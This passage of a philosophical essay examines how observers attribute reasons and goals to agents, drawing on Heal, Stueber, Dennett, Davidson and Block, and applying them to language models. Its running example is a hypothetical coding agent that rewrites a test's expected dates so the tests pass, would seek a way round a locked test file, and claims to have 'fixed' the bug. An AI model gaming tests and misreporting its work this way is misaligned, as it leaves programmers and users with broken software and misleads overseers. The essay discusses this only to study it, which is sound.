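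Suppose Ana is visiting a town on a Saturday evening. She wants a good dinner, and she sees that the restaurant on the corner is empty. We would expect her to walk past, because a restaurant with no customers on a Saturday evening is probably a bad one. Ben also wants a good dinner and sees that the restaurant is empty, but he lives nearby and knows that it opened two minutes ago. This belief and desire give Ana a reason to keep walking, but they give Ben no such reason, not even one outweighed by something else in the restaurant's favour, because given what he knows, the lack of customers is no evidence about the food.

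A theory theorist could amend the generalisation to say that people who want a good dinner avoid empty restaurants unless the restaurant has only just opened. But the whole town might also be at home watching a cup final, or a false fire alarm might have just sent the customers into the street. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, yet we recognise each new one as soon as someone mentions it. We do this by thinking about restaurants, and knowing more psychology wouldn't help much.

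Heal's argument, spelled out, goes roughly like this:

1. What someone will conclude from a belief depends on which of her other beliefs are relevant to it.
2. Nobody has a theory that says in advance which beliefs are relevant to which.
3. People nevertheless cope with relevance fairly well whenever they think about the world on their own account.
4. So to find out what someone else will conclude, we have to take up her beliefs and think about their subject matter ourselves.

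The difficulty in the second step is known as the frame problem. It first came up in artificial intelligence, when researchers tried to specify which of the many facts stored in a robot it should take into account before acting, and which it can safely ignore. Heal points out that a theory theorist has to assume that the problem has a solution and that we all already know it, having learned it as small children.

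The second step is also the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Heal says she has not shown that a humanly knowable theory of this kind is impossible. Language models now handle relevance well enough to talk sensibly about restaurants, but this does not show that anyone has found such a theory. Their developers trained networks on text, and nobody has managed to extract a theory of relevance from those networks. If I asked a model what Ana would do, I would be consulting another system that can handle the subject of restaurants, which is closer to Heal's method than to applying a theory.

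Heal's more general reason for her view is that the ability to think about thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about their objects. Theory theorists treat knowledge of thoughts as separate from knowledge of their objects, just as knowledge of bank rates is separate from knowledge of babies. Heal compares thinking about thoughts with thinking about what is merely possible. Someone who wonders what would happen if it rained relies on the same understanding of rain as someone who judges that it is raining. It would make no sense to say that a person has two theories of the weather, one for actual rain and one for possible rain, even if scans showed that different parts of the brain were active in the two cases.

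### Stueber on context and standpoint

In *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), Karsten Stueber used Heal's point to answer Hempel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, he agrees with Hempel that explanations that give someone's reasons are causal, and that they implicitly rely on generalisations about beliefs and desires. But he argues that these generalisations can't establish that a particular belief and desire were a person's reasons. A thought is a reason only in the context of the agent's other relevant thoughts, as the difference between Ana and Ben shows. Since nobody can say in general which thoughts are relevant, we have to find out by re-enacting the agent's thinking. If Stueber is right, re-enactment is part of how we justify an explanation, whereas Hempel thought it was only a way of coming up with one.

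Stueber also argues from the agent's standpoint. Suppose I criticise President Clinton because I believe he had an affair. To treat this belief as a reason, I have to regard it as mine. Merely recognising that Linda believes it gives me no reason to criticise Clinton. Stueber concludes that to see how Linda's belief could be a reason for her, I have to entertain it myself and, in imagination, identify it as my own. On his view, someone could list all her mental states correctly from outside and still not see any of them as a reason.

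In her review of *Rediscovering Empathy*, Janet Levin thinks both arguments show less than Stueber claims. If people who re-enact each other's thinking usually get it right, there must be patterns in what agents with certain values and interests find important. A theorist could in principle state those patterns, at least approximately. Re-enactment would then be very useful but not indispensable.

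Successful predictions require patterns, but a theory that captured them would have to cover opening hours, cup finals, fire alarms and everything else that might affect where people eat. It would contain most of what the observer knows about the world, and the observer would have to think about restaurants to apply it, so most of Heal's position would still hold.

Levin's reply to the argument from standpoint is more damaging. People seldom mention their beliefs when they give reasons for what they are doing. They say "because he had an affair", which is a claim about Clinton. If I later change my mind, I may explain my old criticism by citing what I used to believe, but to do that I only need to know what I believed and what part it played in my reasoning. Levin asks why I would need more in Linda's case. I think she is right that I don't have to imagine the belief as my own. But I still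 have to see how an affair might count against a president, and I can do that only by thinking about presidents and affairs. So the argument from context holds up better than the argument from standpoint.

### Simulation, co-cognition and re-enactment

de Bruin (2010), in *Mind in practice*, describes how the main versions of simulation differ. In Alvin Goldman's version, the predictor creates pretend beliefs and desires to match the other person's. She feeds them into her own decision-making system while it is "off-line", meaning disconnected from action, and attributes the decision that comes out to the other person. The method works only if the two people's systems operate in relevantly similar ways. The predictor also has to identify her own pretend states by introspection, and de Bruin complains that Goldman never properly explains how she does this. Robert Gordon thinks that we don't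 first imagine ourselves in the other person's situation and then transfer the result to them. We imagine being that person in that situation.

Off-line simulation is an empirical hypothesis about the machinery of the mind. Heal argues that if simulationists claim only this, their dispute with the theory theory may disappear. She relies on the philosopher Martin Davies's account, on which someone tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its statements, something inside her plays a causal role that corresponds to the statement's logical role. Heal then imagines disconnecting her own heart and using it to predict how other people's will behave. She hears that someone has climbed three flights of stairs, gives her heart a matching input, and predicts from its response that his heart rate will rise to 120 beats a minute. The size of her heart and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole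 group of predictions, just as a single statement in a theory of hearts would. By Davies's definition, her heart gives her a tacit theory of hearts, and by the same reasoning a mind run off-line is a tacit theory of minds.

Heal's own claim doesn't collapse in this way. She holds that the ability to think about thoughts extends the ability to think about things, and no definition of tacit knowledge can turn this into the claim that the two are separate. Her claim also helps answer an objection from Dennett, which D'Oro quotes in *The Autonomy of the Human Sciences* (2009). If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on how much I know about bridges. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different, so he concluded that simulation needs a theory too. But to work out what an engineer will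 conclude about the bridge, I need to know about bridges, as Heal says, and don't need a further theory of how engineers get from each thought to the next.

Heal later coined the term "co-cognition" for thinking about the same subject matter as someone else. She claimed to know a priori, without experiments, that thinking about other people's thoughts requires it in the usual and central cases. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply with an invented religious sect whose language Jack doesn't understand. A friend tells him that members who have believed something of the form "p blip q" for more than three days also come to believe "blap q", and that a member called Cam has held a belief of the first form for weeks. Jack can now work out which sentence Cam will accept, although he has no idea what it means. Nichols and Stich agree that we would be lost in daily life without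 co-cognition, but they call this a banal truth that nobody has ever denied. For example, the obvious way to find out what a colleague will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789 is to add them up yourself.

Jack's success does show that someone can predict a belief without being able to think it. But he has only a generalisation about outputs. He can't give Cam's reasons, because he can't tell anyone what Cam believes or how the old belief supports the new one, and he will have no prediction to make when Cam encounters something the rule doesn't cover. *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds* defends a more generous view of theory, on which it too can provide understanding, and simulation differs mainly in how efficient, accurate and risky it is for the person doing it. On that view, Jack's theory is too limited. But a fuller theory would have to explain what the sentences mean, and once Jack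 understood them he could think about their subject matter himself.

Several defenders of simulation claim Collingwood as an ancestor. D'Oro thinks they have misread him, because he was asking what it is to explain something as an action instead of as an event. Much of the dispute between simulation and the theory theory concerns experiments with children, which could not answer that question. In one experiment, children watch a puppet called Maxi see his mother put some chocolates in a box. While he is out, she moves them to a cupboard. Five-year-olds correctly say that Maxi will look in the box, but three-year-olds say that he will look in the cupboard. Theory theorists think the older children have a better theory of the mind, and simulationists think they have learned to take up another point of view.

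D'Oro recognises that Heal and Stueber don't rest their case on experiments. But she says that Stueber, and maybe Heal, trace the difference between explaining actions and explaining events to people's special access to their own minds. For Collingwood, the difference is between two kinds of question, and it would remain even if nobody had special access to their own thoughts. This criticism is convincing against anyone who treats re-enactment as running one's own mind off-line, because simulation delivers a prediction, whereas re-enactment is meant to show why the action seemed reasonable to the agent. Heal is harder to fit into D'Oro's scheme, because an observer can think about restaurants without looking into her own mind. Heal's argument about relevance seems compatible with Collingwood's view, and it adds a reason he did not give why we have to think the agent's thoughts through.

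### When people predict each other badly

Nichols and Stich's best-known objection to simulation is that people sometimes mispredict each other in systematic ways. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket and the others were given one. When an experimenter later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted almost nine dollars on average and the others about two. Most people who hear about the experiment don't expect such a large difference. If they were running their own decision-making systems on the same situation, they should make the same odd choice as the office workers and so predict it correctly, whereas if they were applying a theory, they could mispredict it because the theory was wrong.

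In *Folk Psychology and Mental Simulation* (1998), Davies and Stone describe two replies. One is that the predictors started from the wrong inputs. The ticket holders may have had good reasons for their prices that a description of the experiment couldn't convey. In the other, Heal claims only that simulation lets us follow another person's thinking where one thought rationally supports the next. Choosing a ticket doesn't make it more likely to win, so we need experiments to discover that people value the tickets they chose more highly, and can't work it out just by thinking about lottery tickets.

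People are also good at predicting some mistakes, which is a problem for this reply. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described flying instructors who praised pilots for unusually good manoeuvres and criticised them for unusually bad ones. The instructors noticed that pilots usually did worse after praise and better after criticism, and concluded that praise was not an effective way to train pilots. They had overlooked that an exceptional performance is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the instructor says. Most people would have predicted the instructors' conclusion, because they would have made the same mistake. So simulation seems to depend on how similar the predictor is to the person being predicted, and very little on whether either is rational.

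Davies and Stone answer that these predictors are right by luck. They wrongly believe that the instructors' conclusion is correct, and wrongly assume that the instructors will draw the correct conclusion, so the two errors cancel out. Someone who has since learned about the statistics can make the same prediction without luck by remembering how she used to reason, and she will still find the mistake easy to understand. Nichols and Stich are not persuaded by Heal's restriction. They say that no plausible intuitive standard of rationality separates the cases people predict well from those they predict badly.

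I think Nichols and Stich have the stronger argument about prediction. But we can predict people's behavior well and still be as puzzled by it as before. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, many volunteers followed instructions to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Davies and Stone cite Simon Blackburn's remark that someone could learn how most volunteers behaved, correct her predictions, and still be baffled by the volunteers. She might even discover that she would have done the same, and be baffled by herself.

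### Actions done out of emotion

In *Empathy for a reason?*, Boisserie-Lacroix and Inchingolo (2021) object that Stueber's account leaves out actions that people do out of emotion. In one example, which they take from the literature, Jane hates Joan and gouges holes in a photograph of her. Jane doesn't believe that this will hurt Joan, so we can't find a belief and a desire that would make it sensible. They argue that to understand her we need to imagine what her hatred feels like. They call this experiential empathy and think it can succeed even when there are no reasons to discover, as when someone screams in pain.

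One could reply that Jane doesn't act for a reason, so an account of reasons doesn't have to cover her. But Andrea Scarantino and Michael Nielsen, whom Boisserie-Lacroix and Inchingolo discuss, suggest that she does have a reason of an unusual kind, because damaging the photograph symbolically satisfies hatred's goal of harming the hated person. If so, someone who had never felt anything like hatred might be able to state her reason without seeing its appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two kinds of empathy are hard to separate, since I can share your outrage at someone's rudeness only if I also understand that you believe they were rude. The objection therefore limits the argument from relevance, but mainly for agents who have strong feelings and act on them. It makes little difference in the case of someone adding up a column of figures or working out why a program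 fails on 29 February.

### What the other thinker has to be like

Heal's method works only if the other person considers roughly the same things relevant as we do and draws roughly the same conclusions from them. Heal describes this as an assumption that people are minimally rational, meaning that their thoughts follow the real connections between things. Nichols and Stich suggest, rightly it seems, that the method instead needs shared standards of inference, whether or not those standards are good. Two members of a sect with wildly false beliefs can still predict each other well because they share those beliefs.

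People don't always have enough in common to understand each other's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of school shooters, who sometimes leave behind a manifesto. We can read about their motives and still not see how anyone could treat them as reasons for murder. We then have to fall back on a more detached explanation, such as that isolated or depressed people sometimes do such things.

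A language model might share our standards of inference, because its developers trained it on a vast amount of human reasoning. But the coding agent from the earlier example shows how its reasoning could differ from ours. Programmers thinking about delivery dates naturally think of the customers who will wait at home on the wrong day. The agent may not have treated those customers as relevant when it edited the tests, even if it could have written a good paragraph about them on request. A programmer who simply thought about delivery dates would then mispredict what the agent would do. To do better, they would have to reason from a narrower set of considerations, and they would need experiments to find out which ones to include.

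Even a perfect match would not show that the agent has reasons. Heal says her claim is about how ordinary people think about each other's thoughts, and that it leaves open what thoughts are. We work out what else someone will believe from what she already believes, which assumes that she is a thinker. I can predict what a pocket calculator will display for 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum myself, but few people would say that the calculator had a reason for its answer.

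## Predicting from outside by treating the model as rational

Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance predicts a system's actions by assuming that it will act rationally. Similarly, someone can predict what a pocket calculator will display by assuming that it gets its sums right. This works even for sums that nobody has entered before. A list of the keys people have pressed and the numbers that followed is a generalisation about outputs, and it does not help with new sums.

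Dennett also claimed that if treating a system as rational predicts its behavior well enough, the system really has beliefs and desires. If he is right, a language model could have reasons even if nobody has re-enacted its thoughts or examined its network.

### Dennett's three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we find out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict what the clock will do if it is filled with liquid helium, though, we have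 to return to the physical stance.

The physical stance is impractical for a language model, since it would mean following electric charges through a vast number of circuits. The design stance is more useful. Developers post-train models to follow instructions, so users can expect them to follow most instructions. But presumably nobody designed the coding agent from the earlier example to write wrong dates into a test file, so knowing only what its developers intended would have given a programmer little warning.

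The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what someone with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

These steps lead to the earlier prediction that if the programmer locks the test file, the agent will look for another way to make the tests pass. The agent ought to believe the file is locked, because it received an error message to that effect, and it ought to want the tests to pass, because the programmer asked for that.

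Dennett gives rules for the second and third steps. We should assume that a system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. He thinks this rule covers at least nine tenths of what a person believes. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. For example, a man may falsely believe there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the like, then add desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to them.

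These rules are hard to apply to a language model. Its training text contains the full rules for leap years, but it is unclear whether this makes them available to the model in the way experience makes truths available to people. A model also has no need for food, so we have to infer its desires from its instructions, its training or what it says. Dennett warns that language often makes people express desires more exact than the ones they had, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Similarly, a model asked exactly what it wants will probably give an exact answer, whether or not it had any such desire before.

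### Whether the patterns are real

The intentional stance works on a surprising range of things. Dennett's examples include clams that stay shut until they are convinced the danger has passed, and lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. He still holds that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but one we can discern only by using the intentional stance and confirm only by seeing how well the stance works. On his account, a true believer is a system whose behaviour the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously".

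Dennett defends this with a story about a Martian who can predict the motion of every particle on Earth but has no notion of belief. A woman tells someone on the telephone to bring wine home for dinner, and an Earthling who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and can't see how the Earthling did it so easily. According to the passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett thought the Martian would miss patterns in human affairs that persist through countless physical variations. For example, the wine would still arrive if the driver took a different road.

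In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained what makes such a pattern real. Suppose thousands of black and white dots form a picture of five black bars, with a few dots out of place. We could list the colour of every dot, or we could say "five black bars, with about one dot in a hundred wrong". Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if it gets some details wrong. He accepted that two people could prefer different descriptions of the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

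Critics have found this position slippery. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, complains that Dennett makes bold claims and then seems to take them back. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote him describing a consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs do not exist. But whether the intentional stance predicts a system better than some rival method is a factual question, whatever we call the result, and we can state it mathematically.

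### Agents and devices

Suppose the programmer watches the coding agent make five choices. Each time there are two options, and only one of them leads towards passing the tests. If the agent is pursuing that goal, it will take that option with probability 0.9, which leaves room for mistakes. If not, it will take either option with probability 0.5. The agent takes the option that leads towards passing all five times. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the first hypothesis predicted this than the second, is

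0.9⁵ / 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.590 / 0.031 ≈ 19.

By Bayes' theorem, the programmer should multiply her prior odds by this number. If she initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now be about 95% confident that the agent has the goal. If she initially gave the goal a 1% chance, she should now give it about 16%. If the agent had taken the other option once, the ratio would have been only about 2.

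But this calculation compares having a goal only with choosing at random. Suppose the option that leads towards passing is always to edit the test file. If the rule "when a test fails, edit the test file" also gives each choice a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio between the goal and the rule is 1, and five hundred more such choices would not change it. The programmer needs a situation in which the goal and the rule predict different choices, such as one where the test file is locked.

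Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, included rules of this kind in their test. They call a system a device if its outputs are best described as direct responses to its inputs, and an agent if they are best described as serving a goal. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. As devices, they considered every rule that determined the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. There are more than a hundred trillion such rules. As agents, they considered a triangle heading for one of the four balloons and making mistakes at some rate. They averaged over the possibilities within each group, gave the two groups equal prior probability, and calculated

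P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

When the triangle went round in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, though we might say it wanted to avoid walls.

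In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device hypothesis predicted this path better if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but the agent hypothesis did far better if the observer allowed for a change of goal. Which hypothesis did better for the same path therefore depended on the hypotheses the observer had considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability that a system is an agent subjective.

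They also discuss AlphaGo, the program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. One of its networks can play well by responding to each position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Brevity might also favour the intentional stance for a language model, which can have billions of weights. But we can use "it wants to win at Go" to predict what the network will do only if we can work out what a good move would be.

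### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but they measure degrees of goal-directedness. They define a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it optimises a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome. In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which contains cheese. The utility function gives 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

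Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The researchers don't assume that a mouse that wants cheese always succeeds. For each level of success, they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they don't build in any further assumptions about the mouse. This gives a probability of going towards the cheese of

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse chooses the better option. They then find the value of β that predicts the mouse best, which is the natural logarithm of 2 and gives a probability of 0.8. They score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the mouse did. The score here is −0.50, while a prediction that the mouse chooses at random scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the highest possible value for a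 choice between two options.

The result measures how much evidence each choice gives, on average, that the mouse has the goal rather than choosing at random. Each choice by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it has the goal, while a choice by the other mouse multiplies them by about 1.2 on average. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

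Unlike the test for agents and devices, the definition compares having a goal only with acting at random, so even a mouse that automatically turned towards the smell of cheese would get the highest possible value. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. If we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, we can always invent one that rewards exactly what the system did. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. We would have to measure something the text brings about, such as whether the tests pass, and we could miss a goal we hadn't thought to measure.

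Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is supposed to be trying to reach a black hole, but every route leads into it, so they say that wandering at random would be indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem. If every move has the same utility, the definition gives a value of zero whatever the mouse does, which is correct because nothing the mouse did could be evidence that it wanted to reach the black hole.

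Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. Similarly, the coding agent could be trying to make the tests pass, to get the programmer to accept its work or to finish the task as soon as possible. All three goals could explain why it edited the dates. The programmer can separate any two of them with a suitable experiment, but she could consider an unlimited number of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is right, but once someone has specified the model and the situations in which to test it, how well it fits is not a matter of opinion. The mathematics can't provide a complete list of goals to test.

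### Beliefs and intentions in language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. They first defend the opposite view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models are technologies for passing on what people have written, like libraries or photocopiers. When a photocopier prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because whoever wrote the original page used it to refer to him. They argue that bibliotechnism can also explain the new sentences that models write, which seem to be a problem for it. A new sentence can still get its meaning from human writing, because the model takes its words from intelligible text and reliably combines them into more intelligible text.

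They think new names are a harder case. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using the name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. The model presumably didn't get this reference from its training text, because probably no one there had called Robespierre by that name.

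The name could still get its reference from people in some other way, for example from the user who asked for it. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would refer to Robespierre even if a program that generated prompts at random had produced the request. They find it simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Attributing this intention also lets us predict how the model would answer other questions. For example, it should say that Starlight was born in Arras. For an interpretationist, the example is therefore evidence that the model has intentions.

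The strength of this evidence depends on how plausible we find interpretationism. Suppose someone gives it a 20% chance of being true and is sure that models have no intentions if it is false. No example of naming could then make them more than 20% confident that models have intentions. A weaker explanation is that the model has some internal state that links the new name to Robespierre. This might predict the same answers without any intention, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that the example also supports internal representations of this more general kind.

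Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue from a model's behaviour as a whole. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and correctly answers "Paris". They reason that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They claim only that each step is a reasonable inference, and they don't rely on interpretationism or any other theory of what beliefs are.

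The rest of the argument is hard to resist if we accept its first step, but a sceptic will say that ChatGPT "answers" questions only in the sense that a timetable answers a question about trains. Cappelen and Dever reply that we find out that other people have minds by talking to them, without examining their neurons, and that we should treat models the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who demands to see beliefs inside the machine, but a weaker one to someone who says that we trust conversation with people partly because we already know they are creatures like us.

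They also call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind, since children often give irrelevant answers and make things up. An interpretationist can agree that a few mistakes don't matter. But if our reason for saying that a system has beliefs is that ascribing them predicts what it does, we must be prepared to withdraw the claim when the predictions fail badly enough.

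Inconsistent answers are a good test of whether a model can be treated as rational. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Hase and colleagues argue that coherence norms, such as the requirement not to believe contradictory things, apply to some language models but not to others. They also propose measuring how strongly a model believes something from its next-token probabilities. If the norms apply to a model that says a year is a leap year and later denies it, the model has made a mistake. If they don't apply, the contradiction doesn't make the model irrational, just as a library isn't irrational for containing two books that disagree.

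### Whose rationality

All of Dennett's rules depend on what a system ought to believe, want or do, but they give us no way to find this out. Dennett hoped for a general theory of rationality that would combine subjects such as logic, decision theory and game theory. Stich points out that we can't work out from these subjects which beliefs a particular system ought to have or how it ought to act on them, and that until someone has a fuller theory we have to rely on common-sense intuition. Hempel's suggestion that we add a premise about the agent's disposition to act rationally doesn't help either, because we would still need to know which action is rational.

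In practice, the person making the prediction works out what it would be rational for the system to do. Dennett says we get from a system's beliefs and desires to its action by "a little practical reasoning", and the reasoning is our own. To predict a chess computer's move, we have to think about chess until we find a good one. When the programmer predicted that the agent would look for a way round the locked file, she had to consider for herself how someone could get a pass without changing the tests. This looks very much like what Heal described, and a defender of re-enactment could say that prediction from outside involved re-enactment all along.

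The formal tests show that a theory can replace our own reasoning about an agent if the agent's world is small enough. Orseau and colleagues had a computer calculate the best move towards each balloon from every square, so nobody had to work out what to do in the triangle's place. But they had already decided that there were only four possible goals and that only the triangle's position mattered. Nobody can specify in advance everything that might matter to an agent working on a real program. So the tests don't show that a theory could replace our reasoning in the cases that led Heal to her view, or that we reason things through in those cases only because we don't yet have a good enough theory.

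Dennett considered the problem more directly in another 1981 essay, *Making Sense of Ourselves*. He used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, and did not equate it with following any formal system. This seems to leave the standard to the interpreter's judgement. But he denied that interpretation therefore means pretending to be someone else, which was the point of his suspension bridge example. Heal's answer to that example applies here too, since she asks us only to think about the same things as the other person.

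A better answer for the interpretationist is that we need not suppose that the system reasoned as we did. Stich explains this with Dennett's example of two robots that copy a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally reaches the same outputs in a quite different way. The three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance, so we ascribe the same beliefs and desires to all of them. The example shows how the intentional stance differs from re-enactment, even if the philosopher Ned Block is right to object that behaving like a thinker is not enough to be one. We can reason our way to what Sally will do without claiming that she reasoned in the same way, whereas Collingwood's historian does make such a claim about Caesar. So predicting a rational agent involves thinking through a reason for its action, but the prediction can succeed even if the agent did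 not act for that reason.

Davidson accepted more openly that interpreters use their own standards. He asked how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language and beliefs were both unknown. We need to know what she believes to tell what her sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to interpret her so that her beliefs are mostly true and largely consistent by our own standards. He thought interpretation required this, because if we found almost no truth or consistency in what someone said, we would have no grounds for thinking that she had said anything. Cappelen and Dever quote his view that "belief is in its nature veridical", which he held because he thought a mistake was possible only against a background of success.

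In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar boats with their second masts in different places. If the friend has good eyesight and the boat is close by, we may decide that he uses the word "yawl" differently rather than that he is mistaken about the mast. Suppose the coding agent says that it has "fixed" the leap-year problem when it has only changed the test's expected dates. We could say that it has a false belief about the program, that it is trying to mislead the programmer, or that it uses "fixed" to mean that the test no longer fails. Under the principle of charity, we would choose the last interpretation, because it makes the agent's statement true.

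This may be too generous. With a friend, we already have good reason to think he is trying to tell us about the boat. Charity is a way to interpret someone who has beliefs and is expressing them, so we can't use it to show that either is true of the agent. The programmer can still test the charitable interpretation by asking the agent what delivery date the program now gives for an order placed on 28 February in a leap year. If the agent gives the wrong date that the program would produce and says it is wrong, it probably did mean only that the test had stopped failing. If it gives the correct date and says the program produces it, the problem isn't how it uses "fixed".

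## Looking for reasons in the model's internal mechanism

A programmer who asks the agent what delivery date the program now gives is still judging the agent by its answers. In 1981 Ned Block argued that answers could never prove that a machine thinks, because a machine could give all of them without thinking. If he is right, we can't be sure that the coding agent had a reason for changing the dates unless we know something about how it produced the edit. Researchers can study this in a language model by recording and altering the numbers that the network computes.

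### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. They might give the machine a personality by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each reply, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, and prints the next sentence.

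The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

Block says it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent just because they processed information differently from us. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour rule out intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it isn't intelligent. Since Block stipulates that the machine's answers are as good as a person's, this reply works only if something else is wrong with how the machine uses language.

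Block's conclusion is about whether a system thinks at all, but it also matters for what a system believes. If two systems could give the same answers when only one of them had any beliefs, then we can't tell from answers alone what a system believes. An interpretationist might respond that nobody could build Block's machine, so any real system that converses this well must be doing more than looking up replies.

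This does seem to be true of language models. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where nine plus five makes two. At first it got all of its training sums right but did badly on new ones, much as a table of answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it still got them all right and did well on new sums too. Researchers who examined the network found that it now represented the numbers as positions on a circle and added them by moving around it.

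### What would make an internal state a belief

Representationalists look for beliefs among states like these. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, held that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause our actions. On this view, Block's machine would have no beliefs, because its stored sentences never combine to produce new conclusions or plans. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives a further reason to look inside language models. Developers train these models to imitate human writing, so text that sounds as if it came from someone pursuing a goal is weak evidence that the model has one.

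*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions an internal state has to meet to count as a belief. Suppose researchers suspect that a pattern in the coding agent's activations represents the claim that a test is wrong.

1. Accuracy: where the model is in a position to know, the pattern should usually appear when a test really is wrong and not otherwise.
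2. Coherence: the pattern should fit with the model's other representations, so that it doesn't represent the same test as both wrong and right.
3. Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the pattern in the same way whether the test is about leap years, currencies or anything else.
4. Use: the pattern should affect what the model does, such as whether it edits the test.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to count a structure inside a model as a belief. They expect many structures to be roughly coherent without being beliefs. Uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth in the same way across subjects, is especially valuable because it would let researchers find out what a model believes about a subject they haven't already checked. Uniformity comes in degrees, and they expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle.

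A state that met all four conditions would help the programmer find out which train of thought led to the edit, a question re-enactment could not settle. If the agent was only taking its instructions too literally, it might not have represented the tests as wrong.

### How probes work and how they fail

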